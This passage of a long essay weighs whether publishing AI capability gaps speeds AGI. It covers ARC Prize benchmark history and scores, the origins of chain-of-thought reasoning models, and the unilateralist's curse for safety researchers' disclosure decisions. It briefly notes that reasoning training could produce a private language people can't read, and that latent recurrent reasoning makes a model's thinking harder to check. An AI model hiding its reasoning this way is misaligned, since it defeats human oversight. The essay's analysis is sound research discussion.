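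ARC Prize, which was set up to counter secrecy, is now a foundation that asks donors to support "safe and open AGI". Chollet and Byrnes therefore disagree about whether earlier AGI is worse, as well as what to do about it.

The prizes are modest by the standards of AI companies. In 2025 the highest score earned $25,000 and the best paper $50,000, according to ARC Prize (2025), and nobody reached the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. For 2026 the foundation offered $2 million across two contests. Entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so contestants can't send the puzzles to commercial models, which the foundation tests separately.

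### Three tests and their scores

When the prize launched, the best score on the hidden puzzles of the original test, ARC-AGI-1, was 34%. The leading team had trained a language model on millions of synthetic puzzles, then trained it further on the demonstrations for each puzzle it had to solve. In an informal attempt, Claude 3 Opus, an ordinary language model, scored about 25% on the public puzzles.

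Then in December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* called the result a major turning point. With about 172 times as much computing power, o3 reached 87.5%, at a cost of thousands of dollars a puzzle. OpenAI had trained this version on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. That was allowed, since Chollet had published them for training, but it meant o3 had been trained on the test's format, unlike a person taking the test for the first time.

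The foundation released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and leading models first scored about 3%. By December the contest winner had reached 24% at $0.20 a puzzle. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20. The company Poetiq reached 54% at about $30 with software that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers. The same model had scored 31% without that software.

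A year later, four contest teams passed 85%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. Her press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), adds that her system had no internet access and used open-source AI. Anyone can now download a program that scores almost four times as high as the best contest entry of 2025.

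ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games that come with no instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Scores depend on finishing and on how many actions the player takes. People can solve every game, but at launch every frontier model scored below 1%, as The Decoder reported, and the best scored about 0.5%.

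The scores since then depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for both harnesses in September 2026, and Faisal gives newer ones from December.

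| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Standard harness in December with 81.2%. The winning entry in the separate offline contest scored 72.56%, and no one claimed the $700,000 Grand Prize.

Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, come from different harnesses, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, but news stories often set them side by side. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, far above its best Standard result. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already blamed GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result on the lack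 of retained reasoning and compression.

The Standard figure is the right one for comparing companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. But the adapter result matters to anyone who thinks language models lack memory, because much of what looked like a missing ability disappeared when the surrounding software stopped discarding the model's work.

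### What publishing the gap changed

Chollet's test gave developers a target. By the end of 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI had all reported ARC scores in the documents they publish with new models, according to the prize's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The Decoder wrote that laboratories were tuning their systems to the test. ARC Prize found a sign of this while checking Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt listed numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, yet the model reasoned about green and magenta squares, matching each number to its correct ARC colour. ARC Prize concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training, but couldn't tell whether Google had intended this.

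Chollet foresaw the problem in his 2019 paper, where he noted that winning Kaggle entries are often so specialised for the contest that they fail on the real version of the problem. *PotARCin* (2026) examines the same concern for ARC-AGI-1, on which models now score near the maximum, by testing whether a model that solves a puzzle has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related ones. To the extent that developers trained for the test, publishing it raised scores without bringing AGI closer, which would be harmless from Byrnes's point of view.

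The prize also got laboratories to pay attention. In 2024 Chollet said that big laboratories had tried ARC and kept the results to themselves because they were bad. After his interview with Patel, some observers were surprised by how many people in AI had never heard of ARC. Two years later OpenAI published an article to explain away a low score. A company that cares this much will look into why its model fails, and the foundation helps by publishing its own analysis. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how the foundation reviewed 160 game runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both still scored below 1%, and sorted the failures into three patterns.

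That is free debugging for the companies Byrnes would least like to help. It is much harder to say how much it sped them up. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, three months after the prize began, so the work behind it must have started before the prize. Models have also improved just as sharply on tests that didn't identify what they were missing, such as the hardest part of FrontierMath. The most likely explanation for most of the rise in ARC scores is that models were getting better at many things at once.

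The timing also shows that describing the gap wasn't enough by itself to close it. With each test, Chollet published a description of the gap, some public examples and a way to score attempts. ARC-AGI-1 still lasted five years before o3, and its description went almost unused in that time. The Decoder called ARC-AGI-2 effectively saturated after one year, and Astra passed 60% on ARC-AGI-3 within six months. More money and attention may account for part of the acceleration.

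### What the contestants found

Contestants have published their methods as well as their scores. The top entries of 2024 and 2025 used test-time training, in which a program adjusts a network's parameters on a single puzzle's demonstrations before answering that puzzle. The network learns the puzzle's rule by the same process it learned everything else. The program can turn three demonstrations into more training examples by rotating the grids or swapping the colours.

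Others used program search. In our falling-squares puzzle, a search might run thousands of short programs, such as "reflect the grid" or "move each colour to the bottom row", on the demonstrations and keep any that reproduce both outputs. Chollet had recommended combining this with deep learning, which can suggest programs to try first.

In 2025 many entrants turned the search into a refinement loop, in which a model proposes a program, runs it and revises it based on the errors until it fits every demonstration. Jeremy Berman's version evolved instructions in English, while Eric Pang's evolved Python code and saved useful pieces for later puzzles.

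ARC Prize expected refinement methods to move "behind the API", meaning into the commercial models, and there is some evidence that they did. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that software for guiding models, which had spread during the ARC-AGI-2 period, was by then part of programming tools such as Claude Code and Codex. But programmers have always written code, run it and fixed it, and Claude Code was already in use before the 2025 contest ended, so the companies could easily have arrived at the same loop without the contestants.

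Test-time training is better evidence because it is more distinctive. It is the contest's most successful published remedy, and it addresses the complaint that language models can't learn on the job. Two years after it first won, it has not visibly become part of the big commercial models, which still usually keep their parameters fixed while people use them.

Ideas mostly seem to travel from the AI labs to the contest entrants. ARC Prize gave entrants to its 2026 contest a template built on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. According to ARC Prize (2026), one of the first milestone winners added extra components around it but scored best with all of them switched off.

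Byrnes would probably worry more about entries that need almost no computing power than about the large laboratories. He expects AGI to come from a low-compute learning algorithm that researchers develop on toy problems and publish, and the contest pays people to do something close to that. The best paper of 2025 described the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters. The model starts with a guess at the answer and a scratchpad, updates the scratchpad several times, uses it to improve the guess, and repeats this up to 16 times. It solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. Another prizewinner, CompressARC, has only 76,000 parameters and no prior training. It learns each puzzle by looking for the shortest description of it. Running on a gaming chip, it solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1. By the end of 2026, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on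 the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

None of these networks can do anything except grid puzzles, and nobody has shown that their methods work on the messier problems people face. But they learn from very few examples, which Byrnes thinks brains do and language models don't. The search has also grown, from 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest to 8,466 across the two contests of 2026. The argument for silence is probably strongest here, but we can't yet tell whether it is right.

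### Naming a gap and supplying the remedy

Developers who read Chollet's 2019 paper learned that AI systems were bad at picking up new skills from a few examples. This was more useful than only naming a missing capability, such as "long-term memory", because the paper's puzzles defined success and gave developers something to train on. But the paper did not explain how to solve the puzzles, and solving them took five years.

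Some people have published remedies too. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a solver without deep learning to find out what deep learning is missing. Their solver looks for short programs that explain the demonstrations. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each, and 31.53% on the contest leaderboard when combined with the previous year's winning neural network. They released the code for anyone to use and sketched ways to get language models to turn themselves into hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs.

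Byrnes asks people not to do this, but Case and Danger think it could make AI safer, because people can read every step of the program's reasoning. The design works only for grid puzzles and, in another version, for finding equations that fit data. The sketches for language models are only proposals. So even someone who publishes everything may supply a remedy for the test and only a hint for the larger problem. The distinction between gap and remedy holds, but a test with public examples narrows it, since a developer with enough computing power can train against the gap without understanding it.

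### Was Chollet's diagnosis right?

In 2024 Chollet doubted that language models, or any approach driven mainly by scaling, would solve ARC. He thought the models depended on having seen similar things before and that progress needed program search. He also said that the question was empirical and that he would care how a system got its score. General-purpose models from the large laboratories have since closed the gap on all three tests, at least with the adapter.

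Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, says that reasoning models are a new technology, not just larger versions of earlier language models, and that their invention matters as much as that of language models did. It describes a chain of thought as a program written in ordinary language, which the model refines as it goes. On this account, developers succeeded by doing roughly what Chollet had recommended. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accordingly lists plain language models separately from reasoning systems.

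Astra's behaviour gives this some support. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation for each game, recording object positions and the order of its planned moves. In a different harness that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added programs for combat and for moving guards, and checked their predictions against what happened. Writing programs to model an unfamiliar world is very like program search.

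But the result doesn't fully vindicate Chollet, because a reasoning model is still a language model. It fits the claim that size alone was not enough, but it counts heavily against the idea that solving these tests required something other than a language model. And if any success can be redescribed afterwards as program search, we can no longer use his diagnosis to predict which systems will fail. OpenAI hasn't published how it built Astra, so outsiders can't check whether it added a mechanism that would settle the question.

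The foundation has made one clear prediction that failed, and it reported the failure itself. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level as the human baseline. In the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is close to a direct test of Chollet's idea of efficiency, but it counts only experience gained inside the game. His definition also counts relevant prior knowledge against a system, and nobody knows how much of that knowledge Astra got from its training.

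Chollet was among the early reviewers of the September post, which called Astra a step change but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The post explained that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system had reached it. It is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says will test whether AI can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

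This is hard to reconcile with the standard Chollet gave in December 2024, when he said AGI will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people and hard for AI. Coming up with a new idea is not easy for most people. If ARC-AGI-4 is also hard for them, a machine could fail it and still be AGI by that standard. To show that a gap remains, the foundation would need a task that ordinary people do easily. Better candidates may lie outside puzzles and games, in work like the job Patel still gives to a human editor.

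## Reasoning models as a test of whether silence mattered

Before 2024, critics often complained that language models couldn't deliberate. A model did about the same amount of computation for each token whether the question was easy or hard, and it usually began its answer at once. Developers have since added this ability by training reasoning models, so deliberation is one of the few missing ingredients whose whole history we can date. Some people identified the gap, others proposed remedies, and the company that first released a product built on one of those remedies kept its method secret.

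This is a natural, or unplanned, experiment. It has no control group, because nobody can rerun those years with everyone keeping quiet. But the dates show how many people had the idea, how long it went unused and how long the secret lasted.

### How the models learned to deliberate

A language model can use its own writing as scratch paper, since writing 500 tokens of working gives it 500 more rounds of computation before it answers. Early models did this badly, and usually only when someone asked them to. Developers later trained models to do it well through reinforcement learning.

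The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo and colleagues, 2025). For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts. Attempt i earns a reward rᵢ, which is essentially 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its "advantage" is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a model this way without any worked examples, and its accuracy on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to recheck its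 own steps.

The formula also shows why having the idea wasn't enough. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem one time in a thousand has a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, while one that solves it one time in ten has an 81% chance. The method therefore needs a model that is already fairly good, and developers got such models largely by scaling.

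Some people who worry about AI disliked the result. *o1 is a bad idea*, an essay about OpenAI's first reasoning model, pointed out that this training rewards any pattern that leads to better answers, which could include a private language people can't read. Researchers still disagree about whether the models really reason, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). That dispute matters less here, because the old complaint implied that models would fail at problems requiring many steps, and they now solve a great many of those.

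### Who had the idea, and when

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI when it built GPT-3, was one of the earliest people to describe the remedy. In 2016 he proposed that models trained on human feedback could solve harder problems by using chains of thought and splitting tasks into parts. He published the idea because he thought it would make AI safer. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) recalled this plan with some pride and said it had seemed to him the easiest path to safe AI for about seven years. The year after his proposal, Ling and colleagues (2017) trained a network to write out its reasoning for algebra problems, in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*.

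The best-known statement that deep learning lacked deliberate reasoning came from Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's pioneers, in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2019. He borrowed the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. He said deep learning was good at System 1 and needed to acquire System 2. Bengio later became one of the most prominent people warning about AI, but in 2019 he was telling thousands of AI researchers what to work on. He favoured networks that would represent the world through a few abstract concepts and their causes. He was right about what was missing, but models turned out to be able to deliberate well enough in ordinary text.

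GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, and users soon found that they could get it to work through problems in steps. Users of the message board 4chan who played AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on GPT-3, got fictional characters to talk through problems such as arithmetic. The writer Gwern's bibliography of the subject, the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, lists several 4chan threads from that year, as well as tweets from 17 July. In 2026 The Atlantic told the story under the headline "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning".

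Robertson (2020), in *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, used the same game to make GPT-3 add up a list of numbers. He got it to break the job into steps, then gave the steps to separate copies, one to pick out the next number and another to keep the running total. The copies managed small sums but struggled with large ones. Robertson called the idea "un-original" and thought any patient person could reproduce his results in an hour, though one reader who tried got nothing nearly as good.

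This fits Christiano's report three years later that chain of thought had appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that people inside OpenAI had discussed it before they trained the model. He thought it failed to spread because few people had access to GPT-3 and the trick didn't yet work very well. The dated posts support his account of the public discoveries. He is our only source for the conversations inside OpenAI. He was there, but he was writing to argue that sharing information about models does more good than harm.

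If he is right, one person's silence could have achieved very little. Suppose three people independently discovered the trick during those two months. The average gap between discoveries would be about 20 days, so if one of them had kept quiet, everyone else would have waited about that long for the next. That delay would probably not have mattered, since nobody released a reasoning model for another four years.

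Published papers described the rest of the method. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had a model write many solutions to each school mathematics problem and trained another model to pick the best one. This nearly doubled the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 trained on such problems in the ordinary way. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (January 2022), Wei and colleagues at Google put a few worked examples in front of each question, which raised the score of Google's largest model on similar problems from about 18% to 57%. Small models benefited little or not at all.

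*STaR*, by Zelikman and colleagues, appeared two months later and contains most of the modern method. A model writes out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers keep the chains of thought that reached the correct answer. If the model gets a question wrong, they show it the answer and ask it to find reasoning that leads to it. They train the model on the reasoning that reached correct answers, and repeat. In terms of the four levels of disclosure, *STaR* went further than Bengio, who had named a lack, by giving a working design that anyone could copy.

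OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) tested a different kind of checking, called process supervision. People marked about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions as right or wrong, and a checker trained on these marks was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on final answers. OpenAI released the marks publicly. DeepSeek later tried checking individual steps while developing R1 but abandoned it, so in this respect the 2022 recipe was closer to what eventually worked.

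By mid-2023, every main part of the method was public, but people did not yet agree that it mattered. In a reply under Christiano's post, a reader (apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong) predicted that developers would rely more and more on end-to-end reinforcement learning in complicated environments, and that this would greatly improve performance. Christiano guessed that such training would make at most a marginal difference, probably less than training on human feedback had made. He offered to bet instead that the gap between a model's immediate answers and its answers after a chain of thought would keep widening.

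Each of them was right about something. The gap did widen, largely because of reinforcement learning. Christiano had known about chain of thought for longer than almost anyone, yet he underestimated the training that would make it powerful. This supports Leo Gao's claim that ideas are plentiful but knowing which are correct is rare. A safety researcher who was sure of the answer in 2023 would have had something worth withholding. But the reader who predicted it did so publicly on a forum that many people at AI companies read, and there is no sign that the prediction changed anyone's plans.

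### What OpenAI's secrecy bought

In November 2023, news outlets began reporting on a secret OpenAI project on reasoning, called Q* and later Strawberry. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that results improved with more training and more time to think. It didn't publish the algorithm or the training data, and it hid the raw chains of thought from users, partly for competitive reasons.

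Outsiders could not easily work out the details. Three months later, Brandes, a LessWrong contributor who had hoped companies would stick to pure language modelling, wrote that he hadn't found many credible reports of how the latest models were trained. Many papers claimed to explain o1, but few reproduced its behaviour.

DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's details to build its own reasoning model. It released a preview on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, it released R1 for anyone to download, with a paper describing the method. On the same day, another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced a model trained in a similar way. Google had released a reasoning model in December.

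These gaps are shorter than the time it would take to discover the method from nothing, because DeepSeek was already well into the work before OpenAI announced anything. *DeepSeekMath*, which the company published in February 2024, introduced the group-based formula above and used it to improve a small model at mathematics. The secret lasted only four months when a capable rival had already started on the method, and we can't conclude from this case that secret methods last only that long in general.

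OpenAI had also revealed that its method worked, which was the most useful fact about it. In 2022, a reader of the *STaR* paper could reasonably doubt that a bigger version would be worth the money, but nobody running a large laboratory could doubt it after September 2024. For the ten months before that, OpenAI had kept both the results and the details secret, and no rival released a comparable model. This is weak evidence that secrecy slowed rivals, because base models were improving throughout and rivals may not have been ready. But it suggests that a company keeping quiet about a working system can slow others down more than a critic withholding an argument, because the critic has no results to hide.

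The method also turned out to be cheap. DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the language model it started from. In early 2025, academic groups spent much less:

| Project | What its makers did | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Used reinforcement learning to teach a small model a number game | Under $30 |
| s1 | Trained an open model on 1,000 chains of thought from a Google reasoning model | About $50 |
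| Sky-T1 | Trained an open model on chains of thought from Alibaba's reasoning model | About $450 |

These figures can mislead, because all three projects began with a language model that somebody else had paid to train, and TinyZero's model learned little beyond its game. Sky-T1 and s1 learned by copying the output of a model that already had the ability, rather than by rediscovering the method. Sky-T1 did this ten days before R1 came out. For the argument about silence, the copying may matter more than the low prices, because a company can lose much of its secret simply by selling a product that displays its reasoning.

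The ability then spread through the industry in about a year. According to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, a review from the education company DeepLearning.AI, at the start of 2025 models reasoned step by step only when prompted, but by the end of the year most new ones did so by default. The description of early 2025 overlooks o1 and R1, which already reasoned without being prompted to, but the change was still fast.

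### What the ingredient was worth

The history of reasoning models would be a poor test if reasoning had added little to what models can do, because researchers would have had little reason to keep the idea quiet. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives a rough measure of how much it added. The index combines many benchmark results into one scale, so we can compare models released years apart even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks.

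Epoch scores GPT-4 at 125.8 and o1 at 142.3 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. It scores GPT-6 Astra at 167 on its September 2026 page about that model. The best score rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to the full version of o1, which came out in December 2024. It rose by 24.7 points in the next 21 months, to GPT-6 Astra. The extra 8.2 points would have taken about ten months at the earlier pace.

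This calculation counts o1's gains in the "before" period, which makes the ingredient look less valuable. Epoch avoids that by estimating when the trend changed. It found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024, at about 15 points a year, which implies about 8 points a year before then. At that slower pace, the score would have risen by only 14 points in the 21 months after o1, and the shortfall of nearly 11 points would have taken about 16 more months to make up.

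Both numbers are based on the assumption that reasoning caused the whole acceleration, but Epoch estimates that the acceleration began in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Such statistical estimates can easily be off by a few months, so reasoning models may still be the main cause. But developers were also spending far more on computing power and improving their training data, and either could have contributed. So 10 to 16 months is probably near the top of the plausible range.

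Even at the top of that range, one person could have delayed AI by a year by keeping quiet only if they were the only source of the idea. If someone's silence had postponed the whole change by a month, the best score would have ended up about 0.4 points lower on the first of these estimates, which is roughly two weeks of progress at the earlier pace. So many people were publishing the same idea that it is hard to see whose silence could have caused a month's delay.

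### Did anyone keep quiet about it?

No safety researcher seems to have said afterwards that they foresaw reasoning models and deliberately kept quiet. That doesn't show that nobody did, because someone whose idea became public anyway has little reason to claim it years later.

Another commenter under Christiano's 2023 post came closest, writing about software that lets a language model pursue a goal over many steps. The commenter said that some people in AI safety had expected such agents, but many of their colleagues were surprised. Perhaps, the commenter wondered, policies of withholding insights had left safety researchers less informed than the developers, who were discussing the subject openly. The commenter still thought it better, on balance, to keep those policies for now.

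MIRI had stopped publishing most of its results in 2018, but it publicly offered $200,000 in prizes, and another $1 million for anyone who could work at a larger scale, to build a dataset for training language models to produce visible thoughts (MIRI, 2021). The aim was to make the models easier to understand. MIRI acknowledged that the training might also make them more capable, "though this is not the goal". So an organisation unusually worried about helping developers considered almost exactly this ingredient and decided that the benefit to safety was worth the risk.

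MIRI's decision to publish the proposal doesn't seem to have done any harm. MIRI wanted people to write the thoughts, whereas reasoning models mostly improve through training on chains of thought they generate themselves. *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) announced that the project was closing and described it as an idea that had seemed relatively promising but was still a long shot. OpenAI released o1-preview four months later. If MIRI had kept the proposal secret, developers would still have had *STaR* and the chain-of-thought papers, and safety researchers would have heard one fewer argument for keeping a model's reasoning readable.

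Christiano came to doubt that innovations such as chain of thought depend on particular people. He also thought some people in AI safety credited individual ideas and products with far more influence on the pace of progress than they could have. He reached this view before reasoning models existed, and their history mostly supports it.

### The ideas this test leaves out

The history of chain of thought is evidence about ideas that many people are in a position to find, but it is weak evidence about ideas that people haven't found. If someone had a correct insight in 2020 that nobody else has had since, it would not appear in any bibliography, and that person's silence might have delayed progress toward AGI by six years. Such gaps do happen. Byrnes gives the example of belief propagation, which nobody published until decades after it could have been useful.

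Chain of thought was also unusually easy to stumble on. The model was available through a cheap online game, the experiment took an hour, and the players knew immediately when it had worked. People solve hard problems in steps, so it was natural to ask a machine to do the same. Far fewer people would discover an insight that depends on an unusual knowledge of the hypothalamus or the cortex. If only one person a decade is likely to have it, the same calculation that gave 20 days for chain of thought gives ten years.

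A defender of the dead-end view can also reply that reasoning was never the missing paradigm. Reasoning models are language models with more training, and no one had to replace the transformer or give up text prediction to build them. Byrnes, who includes such training in his definition of an LLM, still expects LLMs to fall short of AGI. On this view, the episode shows only that companies are good at finding improvements to the systems they already run.

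Deciding this afterwards is somewhat convenient. Bengio had presented deliberation as a major step beyond existing deep learning, and if developers had failed to supply it, critics would still be citing its absence as a sign that language models are a dead end. But the reply identifies a real difference in how likely an ingredient is to be found. Tens of thousands of engineers work on language models every day and are likely to come across anything that improves them. Far fewer people are looking for an ingredient that is useful only in some other kind of system, and no commercial product would reveal it.

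Recurrent depth, another possible addition to language models, may be a harder test of the argument. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses it, according to a report by The Information, which was picked up by TechCrunch and then by Slashdot in *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). The model runs the same layers repeatedly before each token, so it can do more thinking without writing it down. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute With Latent Reasoning*, by Geiping and colleagues, had described a working version in February 2025, and researchers had experimented with reusing a transformer's layers since 2018. OpenAI hasn't said whether the 2025 paper influenced it. If it did, an open publication helped a leading developer towards a method that makes a model's reasoning harder for people to check. That would support the case for silence much better than chain of thought does, though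 it would be a reason to withhold a tested design, not a complaint about what language models lack.

Another missing ingredient might also be put to use sooner than reasoning was. o1-preview came out two and a half years after the method in *STaR* became public, partly because the method works best on strong base models, which cost a great deal to train. If Byrnes is right that AGI will need very little computing power, a reader of the crucial paper could test its algorithm on one gaming chip the same week, without convincing a company to pay for the experiment.

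## The unilateralist's curse and the limits of collective silence

Suppose five safety researchers have each worked out the same missing ingredient, and all of them want what is best for humanity. Four decide that publishing it would do harm and keep quiet. The fifth disagrees and posts it, so it becomes public despite the others' silence. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one member of a group can act for all, the act happens more often than the group's pooled judgement would support.

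### One optimist is enough

In their model, an act has a true value V, which is negative if the act does more harm than good. Nobody knows V. Each of n people makes an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If V is negative and p is the chance that any one person wrongly thinks it positive, the chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a disclosure has a true value of −1, and people's errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A person has to overestimate the value by more than 1 to think the disclosure is a good idea, which happens 16% of the time. At least one person will then publish 58% of the time in a group of five, and 97% of the time in a group of twenty. If the group of five voted instead, at least three of them would have to make the same mistake to approve the disclosure,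 which would happen only 3% of the time.

Nobody in the model is selfish or reckless, and the estimates are right on average. But the result depends on the highest estimate, which is usually too high. Auctions have the same problem, because the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it and overpay. Beneficial disclosures are rarely withheld. If the true value were +1, all five people would wrongly hold back about once in 10,000 cases.

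### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people who can act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, enough that the bias would disappear if everyone did the same.

The obvious first step is for the five researchers to compare their reasons. The optimist may discover a mistake, or the other four may. But people can share everything they know and still disagree, and they may not know who else has had the idea. When the decision is whether to disclose an idea, explaining the reasons to everyone concerned may itself disclose it.

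People who can't talk to each other can still adjust their own estimates. My decision to publish matters only if everyone else has decided against it, so I should consider what I can infer from their reluctance. Bostrom and colleagues give an example where true values are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If two people could act, each should do so only when their estimate is above 0.54, and with four people the threshold is 1. For our harmful disclosure, a threshold of 1 reduces the chance that one of the four publishes from 50% to 9%. The chance that someone publishes a disclosure worth +1 is still 94%, so the extra caution does little harm. However, few people could do this calculation for a real decision, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that it is usually practical.

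Their other approach, "comply in action, defy in thought", leaves people free to believe what they like but restricts what they do. Letting the group's tallest member decide would work, because height has nothing to do with optimism, but they don't expect people to adopt that rule. More realistically, people could follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference the following February, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

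Voting on whether to release a secret is awkward, because the voters have to know what it is. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) suggests a way round this. Those who know the secret can imagine that outsiders knew it too, and ask whether most of those outsiders would want it released in the real world, where it is still secret. Byrnes could do this with his ideas about the brain, but he would be guessing the opinions of people who had never heard those ideas.

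### Where the model fits badly

The figures above assume that people make independent mistakes. Safety researchers read many of the same arguments, so if one of them is wrong about the effects of publishing, others are probably wrong in the same way. The table shows what happens if half the variance in each person's error comes from a source they all share.

| Outcome for a disclosure worth −1 | Independent errors | Half shared |
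|---|---|---|
| At least one of 5 publishes | 58% | 41% |
| At least one of 20 publishes | 97% | 65% |
| A majority of 5 approves | 3% | 11% |

Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make a vote less reliable. A commenter on the forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gave the extreme case of a population in which 90% take their opinion from the same guru, so a majority vote reflects only the guru's opinion. The commenter advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". This is hard to follow where people withhold their reasons, because others can copy the conclusion but can't assess it independently.

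The curse also works in reverse. If any one person can block an act, the outcome depends on the most pessimistic estimate, and five people with vetoes would stop a disclosure worth +1 in 58% of cases. Safety researchers have proposed some rules that work this way. Conjecture let a project become public only if every member agreed, and Ruthenis didn't want people to repeat a colleague's idea if any of the researchers they had learned from would object. Such rules keep a lone optimist from releasing an idea but let a lone pessimist block it, so they are an improvement only if wrongly withholding an idea does less damage than wrongly releasing one. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano denied that silence was a safe default, because he thought keeping the public ignorant of what AI can do could easily lead to catastrophe.

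The forum essay's main complaint is that people are already too reluctant to act alone, because they want to fit in, are loyal to their friends, and can lose funding or promotion if they dissent. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle, since much of what we now call progress came from mavericks. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among the officials who could read them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the curse may once have offset excessive deference to authority, but that there may be much less deference to offset now that science rewards originality.

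Institutions can also catch individual mistakes. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, imagines a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to find such dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society lacks this protection, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He thinks future AI fits all three categories.

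Somebody must also turn a published diagnosis of language models into a method, test it and scale it up before it can hurt anyone. Most diagnoses would fail along the way. But while drug trials also test whether a drug is safe, these stages mainly test whether an idea works, so they would filter out the wrong diagnoses and let through a correct one, the kind that worries Byrnes.

### A vote on measuring capabilities

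Ajeya Cotra, a senior grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, tried to apply the principle in 2023. She wanted to pay researchers to measure what language models could do in the real world. She expected this to bring superhuman AI closer, because the results might attract investment or help developers improve their designs. But she thought the benefits were greater, because good measurements could convince people that powerful AI was near, if it was, and let safety rules depend on what the models could do.

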